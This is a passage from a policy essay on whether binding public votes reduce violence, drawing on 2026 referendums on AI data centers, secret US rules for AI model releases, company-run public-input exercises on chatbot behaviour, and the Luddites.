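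Offering residents money to accept an unwanted facility can reduce their support for it. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering for a nuclear waste site. They report in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) that 50.8 percent said they would accept it. When the interviewers asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident a yearly sum, support fell to 24.6 percent. The sums offered ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500, and the amount made no significant difference. When the interviewers raised the offer to those who had refused, only one person changed their mind. The economists found little sign that the payment made people think the site was more dangerous. They concluded that many residents had been willing to accept the site out of civic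 duty, and that the offer led them to see it as a bad deal instead. Voters in the surrounding canton rejected the site in 1995 and again in 2002.

The Swiss result probably doesn't fully carry over to data centers. Half the villagers were willing before anyone mentioned money, whereas only 11 percent of Americans in a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll would support an AI data center in their community, as Whalen (2026) reported in *Voters across the country reject data centers*. A Michigan farmer is unlikely to feel a civic duty to host Oracle's servers, so a payment would undermine less goodwill and might win some people over. The form of the payment may matter too, since a fire truck looks less like a bribe than a check does. But Saline's payments came with a project its board had just refused, and its officials still received threats.

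### Moratoriums

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature became the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium on data centers. The one-year pause covers only certain permits for large data centers and passed 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* gives the threshold as 20 megawatts and adds that the bill requires environmental assessments and new electricity rates.

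Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the legislature's bill. On July 14 she issued her own executive order, which covers facilities of 50 megawatts or more. The order only stops the state's environmental agency from processing certain permits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026). It exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It also does not affect local permits, so a large project that needs no discretionary state permit could still go ahead. The New York Governor's Office's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* describes a pause of up to one year, but the order lasts until the state finishes an environmental study that has no deadline. On December 2 lawmakers and upstate residents were still pressing Hochul to sign the bill,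 according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026).

A moratorium can allow time for public input, though it does not itself give residents a say. New York's environmental law requires officials to take public comment on a draft of the study, and the order requires a technical conference by the end of 2026 and a white paper on connecting large users to the grid by February 12, 2027. If residents can influence the state's rules, the pause will have given them a say earlier than a zoning hearing would; otherwise, it will have postponed the dispute by a year.

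The pause also cost New York fairly little because most large data centers are in other states (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). Still, Bisnow valued the halted projects at $10 billion (*N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development*, 2026), and the state had more than 12 gigawatts of grid connection requests pending. New York is therefore weak evidence of how a moratorium would affect threats in a place like Virginia, where the industry is already large. The clearest local evidence is still the death threat in Marshall, Michigan, which followed a moratorium. When a moratorium has an end date, both sides also know when the dispute will resume.

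### Referendums in 2026

Counts of the data center measures on November 3 varied for several days. Whalen reported on election night that restrictions had passed or were leading in 33 places, with roughly a dozen still to report. Mahoney reported nearly 40 measures in ten states, while *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reported votes in thirteen states. The settled figure is 41 local measures, of which the side that wanted to limit data centers won 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia three days after the vote. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) gives the same total, with 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois.

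Totaling votes across differently worded questions requires deciding which answers count as votes to restrict data centers. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts a "no" on whether a council should approve data centers as a vote to restrict them, and so does Ballotpedia's total.

| What voters decided on November 3 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full or partial bans | 17 |
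| Approved six-month moratoriums, all in Maine | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter-approval rules or a financial guarantee | 5 |
| Rejected rezonings, a new permitted use or terms for negotiation | 6 |
| Went against data centers in non-binding questions | 9 |
| Rejected an extra review for large developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

The side favoring restrictions won 40 of the 41 measures, including 31 of the 32 binding ones and all nine advisory ones. It had also won all six local votes earlier in the year, for a total of 46 wins in 47 votes. Three more measures were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

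These results show what voters want, but they are poor evidence on whether voting reduces violence. Ruddock notes that some towns were rejecting an actual project while others were acting in advance. A town that banned data centers before anyone had proposed one had little violence to prevent. Nearly every vote in 2026 also went the same way, so there are almost no towns where opponents lost a binding vote on a data center and had to live with the result.

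Many petitions never reached the ballot. In Joplin, Missouri, residents collected only about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Marana, Arizona, a group submitted about 2,800 signatures against the rezoning of a 600-acre site, but the town clerk rejected them because the forms lacked legal descriptions of the land. The group then tried to withdraw its petition, and the clerk refused. Another residents' group sued the town for rejecting the petition, and a company sued the town for not allowing the withdrawal. Under political opportunity theory, we would expect more protest from people who lost a formal route, as these residents did, than from people who never had one.

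A successful vote or ban can also end up in court. In April 2026, the council of Monroe Township, New Jersey, banned data centers after months of public outcry. Six weeks later, a developer whose application the council had denied sued local officials for $300 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The case has since moved to federal court.

### Closed meetings and lost local control

Some towns were gaining votes on data centers, but in August Tom's Hardware reported that councils elsewhere were shutting down public comment on them, even as more than 500 towns restricted construction. It is unclear how many councils have done so or for how long. Officials who have received death threats have good reason to want calmer meetings, and American courts let them limit the length and topic of comments as long as they don't silence one point of view. But a council that ends public comment also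 shuts out the peaceful majority, while someone who wants to make a threat can still do so online.

States can pre-empt local rules on data centers, taking away a community's power to regulate them as well as its chance to comment. A 2025 West Virginia law bars counties and cities from enforcing their zoning and noise rules against data centers that the state certifies. Michigan's milder law against *exclusionary zoning* forbids a local government from shutting out a lawful land use for which there is a need, and Related Digital used it against Saline Township. The township had an industrial zoning class that would have allowed a data center but had assigned no land to it, so the company's lawyers called the class "mere window dressing". In nearby Ypsilanti Township, the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory plan a data center that local zoning can't stop, because the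 university is a state institution. 404 Media reported that the township's board has vowed to fight it anyway.

The best study of what happens when a government overrides local refusal concerns wind turbines. Ontario's Green Energy Act of 2009 took away towns' power to block them. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016), the political scientist Leah Stokes compared how voting changed between elections in precincts with and without turbines. Turbine sites depend largely on wind speed, which has little to do with politics, so the comparison is fairly close to an experiment. The governing Liberal Party lost between 4 and 10 percent of the vote in precincts near turbines, with losses extending up to 3 kilometers away. Voters punished the provincial government that had passed the law, but not the same party at the federal level. A later government repealed the Act in 2018.

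Every precinct Stokes studied was under the same Act, so she measured the effect of getting a turbine but could not isolate the effect of losing the power to refuse one. Some of those voters would have been angry about the turbine even if their own council had approved it. The backlash she found was also entirely lawful. Her most useful finding for the claim about violence is that people blamed the right level of government. If opponents of data centers do the same, pre-emption might move threats from township treasurers to state officials, who usually have more protection, but nobody has checked whether this happens.

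State pre-emption can favor either side of a dispute over a data center. West Virginia's law overrides counties that don't want one. Ruddock reports that after the November elections, the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine had both called for statewide pauses, which would override a former mill town that wants a data center.

### Three places in 2026

Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near downtown Los Angeles, held the clearest binding vote of 2026. City officials put a permanent data center ban on the June 2 ballot, according to Baustin's *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (2026). Voters approved it by 86 to 14 percent, which stopped at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to California Planning & Development Report's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). The Soufan Center did not include Monterey Park when it listed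 signs of escalation against data centers in July, but this is weak evidence that the vote prevented violence. The list was short and left out most American cities, and opponents of data centers have little to be angry about in a city where officials and voters agree.

About 100 people came to the September 2025 meeting at which Saline Township's board refused to rezone land for a data center, and several spoke in favor of the project, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. One argued that the owners would otherwise sell the land for solar panels or housing. After the developer and the landowners sued, the township's lawyers said that the case would be hard to win and that the landowners might claim damages. The board met in private for two hours and voted 4–1 to settle, with the supervisor, James Marion, voting against.

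The residents' last hope of stopping the data center was a referendum. On January 14, 2026, the board rezoned the site from agricultural to industrial, believing the court had ordered it to. It reversed the change on January 28, and its attorney explained that a court cannot order a township to zone land in a particular way. The data center would go ahead without the rezoning, so residents had no zoning change to put to a referendum. "Just shrug, shut up, and take it?" asked Kathryn Haushalter, a resident, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026). She alleged that the board had broken the state's open meetings law by not voting on the settlement in public. A judge later refused to let her join the case, Planet Detroit reported.

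By February 11, board members had acknowledged receiving death threats in recent months (Sheldon, 2026, *Saline Twp Board Addresses Data Center, Road Projects at Feb. 11 Meeting*). The treasurer announced her resignation in May. Marion, the only member who had voted to keep fighting in court, left office in June, according to The Sun Times News (2026). On June 1, Michigan's governor posed with Oracle's chief executive at the groundbreaking, and Ypsilanti Township's board later projected the photograph on the wall for most of a three-hour meeting.

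Public pressure did change one later decision. In July the board was due to vote on a tax abatement for Oracle, whose project was by then priced at nearly $44 billion. Residents packed the meeting, and the board delayed the vote (Lee, 2026, *Saline Township board delays vote on Oracle tax abatement*). It then approved a much smaller tax break than one of the companies had proposed (Michigan Public, 2026, *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center*). This advisory input had an effect, unlike the refusal ten months earlier, but it is unknown whether it calmed anyone.

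A referendum would probably not have kept the data center out of Saline, because the developer could have sued over a refusal by voters on the same ground as a refusal by the board. Voters can block a project only if state law allows the town to refuse it.

The council in Mason, a small city near Lansing, began writing zoning rules for data centers in late 2025, before any developer arrived. Residents who thought the rules too weak submitted 700 signatures for a referendum. In March 2026 the council voted 4–2 to repeal the ordinance instead of putting it to a public vote. The mayor said that waiting would have left the city unable to act for five months and that the council could pass the same ordinance again at its next meeting. Residents got the repeal they had sought, but no vote and no lasting rule. Councilwoman Elaine Ferris then faced a recall in November over a vote that, she says,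 was meant to keep data centers out. In *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights*, Figueroa Nogueira (2026) counted at least 28 Michigan officials in eight communities who had faced recall efforts over data centers. Ferris's recall was apparently the only one to reach the ballot. The officials said they had little power to stop the projects, while residents felt unable to remove them from office.

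### When a vote stops the project

If binding votes calm towns, it is most likely because they stop the project. Residents live with the noise, the power lines and the strain on local water, while most of the benefits go to shareholders and users elsewhere. They would see a blocked project as the process working as it should, but developers and officials who want the country to build AI quickly would see it as a failure. If companies had needed voters' approval to build, they would have built almost nothing in the places where the 46 votes went against data centers. Someone who thinks the country needs the computing power can fairly object that every town would like the benefits of AI but prefer that another town host the data centers.

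Refusing a data center may also move the conflict to another town. Suppose a contested project leads to one threat in a town with a binding vote and three in a town without one, and that voters refuse nine projects in ten. If developers take each refused project to a town without a vote, the average project first proposed in a town with a vote causes 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 threats, compared with three if no town had a vote. Researchers who compared the towns would find that voting cut threats by two-thirds, even though it raised the national total. These numbers are invented, but an increase is plausible if developers seek out places where residents can't refuse. Mahoney writes that data centers are already more likely to be in communities of color, which have often had less say over what gets built near them. National rules can also concentrate the conflict. Germany restricts new data centers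 above 70 megawatts to two locations, according to the Soufan Center.

A project that one town refuses can go to another that wants it, and the best precedent is again nuclear waste. Sweden's waste company looked for volunteers in the 1990s. After voters in two northern towns, Storuman and Malå, rejected the project in referendums, the company left and found two municipalities that already had nuclear plants and were willing to compete for the site. One of them, Östhammar, kept a right of veto and approved the repository in 2020. The search took decades, and Östhammar was already used to the industry, but nobody had to force the site on a town. Some American towns might volunteer for data centers in the same way, as the Maine mill town in effect did, but a company that wants servers running within two years will not wait for a town to come forward.

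Whether binding votes reduce the overall risk of violence depends on where developers take the projects that towns refuse. Votes should lower the risk if states let towns refuse data centers and developers move on to willing towns. If only the better organized towns have votes, the votes may mostly shift the risk to other towns.

### A study of binding votes and threats

The ideal study would randomly choose which towns get a binding vote, but no state is likely to agree to that. A researcher could instead list every town where a developer has applied to build a data center since 2025, then sort the towns by whether residents could force a binding vote on the project and whether the developer built it.

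| | Project stopped | Project going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Binding vote | Monterey Park | Almost no cases yet |
| No binding vote | Towns whose council refused | Saline Township, Indianapolis |

Comparing towns that voted down a data center with towns where a project was stopped without a vote would separate the effect of the vote from the effect of stopping the project. To learn whether people accept losing a fair vote, a researcher would need to study towns that voted to approve a data center. There are few of these because data centers almost always lose these votes, so the researcher would have to wait for more towns to vote yes.

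Towns that hold votes differ from towns that don't, usually because their residents are angrier or better organized. Petition rules allow a fairer comparison, because a town whose petition barely reached the required number of signatures should be much like one whose petition barely missed. Towns where a clerk rejected a petition for a technical defect such as a missing legal description, as in Marana, would also make a good comparison group, because such defects have little to do with how angry residents are. Researchers could also compare neighboring counties across a state line where only one state allows referendums on zoning. Lacroix used a similar comparison to study the Voting Rights Act.

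A researcher should ask every council member, planning commissioner and clerk in each town the same questions every three months and request police records of threats against them, rather than rely on news reports. The survey should include school board members in the same towns, who face the same election-year anger but don't decide on data centers. A rise in threats against council members alone would then suggest that the project was the cause. Each record should include how the official voted.

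Most importantly, the study would have to track the project as well as the town, so that if a developer withdraws and applies ten miles away, the total includes threats at the second site.

Death threats are probably too rare for a study of this kind. Suppose one contested town in ten sees a credible death threat within a year, and a binding vote cuts that to one in twenty. A researcher would need about 430 towns with a vote and 430 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Fewer than 40 towns held binding votes in 2026. Milder hostility is easier to study because it is more common. If 40 percent of officials reported threats or harassment without a vote and 30 percent with one, about 130 towns in each group would be enough, assuming five officials per town with moderately similar experiences. Fewer towns than that have voted so far, but enough may have done so by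 the end of 2028 if petitions continue at the pace of 2026.

The timing of threats would help distinguish substitution from procedural fairness, because only the effect of substitution should fade after the vote. Interviews need to start when a developer files its application, since a survey begun after the first shooting would miss the months before it.

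## Public input into which AI models are released

A company can release an AI model without a vote by any elected body, whereas a developer usually needs an elected board to vote before turning farmland into a data center. The company decides when the model is ready, who may use it and what it costs, and most people learn that it exists on the day it goes on sale. Since June 2026 the United States government has also influenced some releases, under rules it refuses to publish.

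### Who decides on a release

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests that cover only cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out a licensing requirement and creates no role for the public.

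The government began intervening in releases before finishing this framework. It put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, the business news site PYMNTS reported. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the export controls a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Anthropic's new model. Anthropic's models returned on July 1. OpenAI complied but said this kind of government access should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

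Think tanks on the right and the left drew the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Legal analysts at Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory system that lacked a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. A company that refused to cooperate might therefore win in court, but it would be suing a government that can restrict its exports.

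In the European Union, companies also decide on their own releases. But since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not ask residents whether they want a particular model, but the Act is public, so they can at least look up what it requires of providers.

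Americans can't give input on which AI models are released. The White House said its framework for testing AI models had met its August 1 deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still secret on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis.

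The administration struck an agreement with the group in September but later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on October 30 the government listed 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. One exemption the government cited covers classified information, and another mainly protects privileged internal discussions, which is an odd fit for a document that officials had called finished.

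Keeping test results secret is reasonable, because a public account of what a model can break into would help attackers, but this doesn't justify hiding the rules for taking part. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The order's text doesn't go that far, since companies may decline to join, but few would feel free to after the events of June. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company or the government delayed a model, which widens the accountability gap that Veilleux-Lepage describes.

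### Trust in the companies and the government

Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans conducted by YouGov in November and December 2025. Abrams cites its finding that 15 percent trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI develops, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 19 percent for state and local governments, 20 percent each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43 percent for independent experts. Anthropic had no obvious reason to make the figure for companies look low.

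Later polls are similar. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most American voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain have an unfavorable view of the big AI companies. Abrams cites polls in which only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, one of the lowest shares in the world.

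Polls show fairly clearly what people want instead. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent support independent safety standards for AI companies. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But most want to slow development rather than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47 percent put legal liability for companies among their top three answers, 29 percent independent watchdogs with real power, and 27 percent slower development.

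These surveys did not give respondents a say in which AI models are released. They do suggest that AI companies are the least trusted of the available sponsors for a public consultation, and that one run by independent experts would start with more trust.

### What companies have asked the public

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, describes projects based on deliberative democracy that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each commissioned. Nearly all the projects on record asked how a model should behave rather than whether a company should release it.

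In 2023, OpenAI offered grants to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), said the grants were meant to complement government regulation, not replace it. Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, received $100,000 each. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many of them found that people's views changed often, even from one day to the next. In every session, one team found a small group who thought it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever anyone else said. A majority vote left that group with rules it strongly opposed. Still, two teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. OpenAI responded by forming a team to build public input into its models.

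An exercise in June 2023 came closer to the question of release. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked people which risks from language models the laboratories should measure and reduce. The Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the exercise and identifies OpenAI as a "committed audience". Participants compared pairs of statements and could add their own. About 1,000 Americans took part, and OpenAI published a response, according to a speech posted by PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government. Such an exercise could influence a release if a company held a model back until it had dealt with the risks people ranked highest, but the company would still make the decision.

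The same nonprofit and Anthropic went furthest in turning opinions into a working model. Anthropic trains its models with a *constitution*, a written list of principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to write and vote on principles for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything the training method couldn't put into practice, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements.

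To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar opinions. For each statement, they multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. If everyone in the larger group, which had about 65 percent of the participants, supported a statement and everyone in the smaller group rejected it, the statement would have won a majority vote but scored 0.

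The law article *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, since a third of the participants could block a principle. But it doesn't protect minorities too small or scattered to form their own group, and people focused on extinction risk might be one such minority.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and math. That version was a research model, but Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about accessibility for people with disabilities, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

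Meta has used *deliberative polling*, a method from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in which a representative sample of people read balanced briefing material, question experts and talk in small groups. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots at a forum, according to the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. People who had never used ChatGPT were more cautious at first than those who had, but the two groups' views generally moved closer during discussion (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). A 2024 forum covered how AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, should behave, and another in November 2025 covered AI glasses and other wearables.

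In the same month as the wearables forum, Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a forum of 503 people from the United States and India. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to those uses if a person had to give final approval. This finding concerns the conditions for deploying a product, so it is more relevant to release than most of these findings. But neither Meta's account nor the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names a product that any company changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of what the company was already focusing on.

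OpenAI has given the fullest account of how it used public input, in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to a series of sensitive prompts. The company then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the rules, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and it acknowledged that a process with so many automated steps may not seem legitimate.

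It also said that changes were less likely for rules with higher priority in the Model Spec. The public therefore had the most influence over the rules that matter least to safety, while people worried about disaster care mainly about the highest-priority rules. This limit may still be sensible, since participants judged single answers without seeing how a permissive rule could help someone manipulate voters on a large scale.

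OpenAI next collected people's reasons. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used some 15,000 criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid, many of them written by the participants. In a follow-up with 982 people, scores based on these criteria predicted which answer a person preferred a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers released the criteria as a tool for studying disagreement and noted that they represent the participants, not OpenAI.

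Civic groups and universities have run their own public consultations. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The law doesn't cover the release of models like ChatGPT. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry, and the British and American government institutes for AI safety used the project's international surveys, partly to decide what to test. These surveys are probably the public's most direct route to the people who examine models before release, though it is a weak one.

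| Exercise | Who took part | What they were asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk priorities, June 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Which risks laboratories should address first | OpenAI published a response |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | A research model, and one principle in Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which answers were best | Some changes to the Model Spec |
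| Industry forum, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | How people should use AI agents | No product change named |

All of these exercises were advisory, and the sponsor chose the question. OpenAI's work on the Model Spec counts as a participatory channel because people outside the company changed a rule before it was final. It also meets the test of leading a company to do something it might not otherwise have done. The others are closer to research, and none gave participants a way to refuse a release.

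Like the zoning hearings, public consultations on how a chatbot should answer come too late. By the time a company holds one, it has already decided to build the chatbot and has usually been selling it for years.

### Why a vote is a weak substitute here

Voting can substitute for violence only if opponents can take part in the vote. In a township, most of the people who will hear a data center's generators can vote on it. No electorate matches the people an AI model affects, who include users in dozens of countries, workers whose employers buy the model, and people who never use AI but fall for a scam written with it. If Americans voted to block a release, they would also decide for users in India. The samples in the company exercises are more international than any national electorate, but they represent the people affected only loosely. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and some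 teams in its grant program found that people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI.

There is also no single decision to vote on. A company may use a model internally for months, show it to the government, give it to selected partners, sell it to everyone and then update it. Approved partners had access to GPT-5.6 while the rest of the public waited. Opponents of a model can't tell which of these steps to fight, whereas opponents of a data center can organize around a scheduled hearing. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can take the model back.

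The companies also compete, so stopping one may not reduce the danger. Suppose the invented man from the earlier example fears a kind of model that five companies are building, and a campaign has a 20 percent chance of stopping each company. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent.

The number of companies is also an argument against violence, because an attack on one executive does nothing to the other four companies. Someone who thought it through would see that, but Abrams points out that an attacker may want to draw attention to the issue, and one famous target is enough for that.

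A secret ballot protects voters, and anonymity would protect the members of a randomly chosen panel in the same way. At present, the public associates almost no one but chief executives with a release, and a secret government framework does not change that.

### Whether any of this reaches someone who expects extinction

These exercises would very probably not have reached Daniel Moreno-Gama, who allegedly attacked Sam Altman's home out of fear of human extinction. The United States has about 270 million adults, so a company that sampled 1,000 new people every month for ten years would reach about one adult in 2,250.

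Even an invitation might not have helped, since a person who thinks the product will kill everyone could see a request to help improve its behavior as mockery. If a participant in Collective Constitutional AI had written that nobody should build such a model, the researchers would probably have removed the statement as irrelevant because it wasn't a rule for a chatbot. OpenAI's participants could rank four answers but couldn't object to the model that produced them.

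Many people share his fear. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People who expect extinction might well win a national vote on slowing AI development, but they would probably lose one on stopping it. Winning a vote to slow development would calm only those who think slowing could still help.

### Trust built over time

Supporters of the company forums can reasonably reply that the forums were never meant to stop one man. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, says that involving the public builds trust and leads to better technology. Over years, a company that asks for the public's views and visibly listens might become harder to portray as an enemy, and fewer people might applaud an attack on it.

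The evidence so far concerns only the people who took part. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum gave it at least 8 out of 10, and some of those in OpenAI's grant projects came away more hopeful about the public's role. Neither result shows more trust in the companies, or any effect on the millions who didn't take part. The chance to speak was enough for the undergraduates in *Action or opportunity*, but almost nobody gets that chance in an invitation-only forum. After more than two years of such exercises, 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide. That doesn't prove the exercises failed, since most respondents had probably never heard of them.

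Researchers could test the reply cheaply by telling a random half of a survey's respondents about a real public-input exercise and what the company changed because of it, then asking everyone whether they trust the company and whether violence against it is ever justified. If only trust changed, the exercise would be good for the company's reputation but would have no bearing on violence. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly, which will show whether trust rises but not why.

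An open consultation can also raise hopes and then disappoint them, as in Folger's experiment. OpenAI reduced that risk by disclosing that it had rejected some of the proposals. A company that advertised a democratic process but published only the changes it liked would risk a backlash.

### A credible power to pause

The stronger reply is that people who fear a model need to know that somebody can stop it. The hypothetical man now values stopping the danger at 10,000. An attack has a 5 percent chance of stopping it, and its drawbacks, including his moral reluctance, come to 64. The drawbacks of campaigning come to 3.

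| Invented case | Campaign only | Campaign and attack |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign has a 2% chance, and an attack would ruin it | 197 | 433 |
| Campaign has a 20% chance, and an attack would not hurt it | 1,997 | 2,333 |
| Campaign has a 20% chance, and an attack would cut it to 16% | 1,997 | 1,953 |

When nobody has the power to pause a model, an imaginary campaigner with an extreme fear of it has almost no hope of success, so he attacks even if that destroys his campaign. When a public body can order a pause and he thinks his side has a 20 percent chance of persuading it, he holds back if he believes an attack would lower that chance by at least four percentage points. A power to pause could therefore influence even someone this fearful, as long as he thinks the pause would come in time and that violence would discredit his cause. However, surveys by Uysal, Drury and Acar cast doubt on whether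 real people substitute peaceful campaigning for violence.

The events of June 2026 showed that a government can hold back a model, but they would do little to reassure someone who fears human extinction. The framework tests for cyber capabilities, so a model could pass and still pose that danger. Such a person also can't read the rules and has no way to ask officials to apply them. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

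Anthropic has proposed a system that comes closer to fitting the argument, with mandatory independent testing and government power to block or recall dangerous models. The public could have a say beforehand in the rules that trigger a pause, since it couldn't sensibly vote on each model within a 30-day window. Congress could debate the law openly, and the public could comment on the details. People could later demand that the government follow those rules. A citizens' assembly could review each decision afterward, when there is time to deliberate.

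The power to pause releases would also create losers. Nearly half of the Americans in Anthropic's survey put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, and some of them would expect a delay to lead to deaths. Companies would lose money and might move their earliest releases abroad. If the responsible body never used its power, the people it was meant to reassure would conclude that the industry controlled it.

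The power would also apply only within the jurisdiction that holds it. RANE's analysts warn that American limits on releases could help Chinese rivals win. The European Commission can keep a model out of the European market but can't prevent its release elsewhere. A national rule might satisfy someone who fears job losses in his own country, but someone who expects human extinction needs every government with a leading developer to have such a power and use it, and he would have to judge for himself how likely that is.

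## A say for workers in automation

Workers usually know who decided to bring in a new machine, and many have had some way to bargain over it, while people who fear an AI model rarely have either advantage. Disputes over machines at work also have a long history of violence and of efforts to replace it with bargaining.

### What the Luddites wanted

In March 1811, knitters in the villages around Nottingham began smashing the stocking frames of employers who paid below the customary rates. Within a year, cloth finishers in Yorkshire and cotton workers in Lancashire were also threatening or attacking machines, all in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Eric Hobsbawm (1952) notes in *The machine breakers* that the government deployed 12,000 troops against them, more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon in Portugal and Spain in 1808.

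The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned unions, as Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France* notes, and Dave Karpf argues that the Luddites smashed machines because of this ban. His explanation is only partly right, because Luddites also petitioned, protested in public and wrote to officials, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*.

The Yorkshire croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by hand, had exhausted their legal options before they turned to violence. They had relied on old laws against finishing machines, but Parliament repealed these laws in 1809 after inquiries in 1803 and 1806, according to *‘Engines of Mischief’* (Randall, 2006). The croppers began breaking machines in February 1812, when trade was poor and food was expensive.

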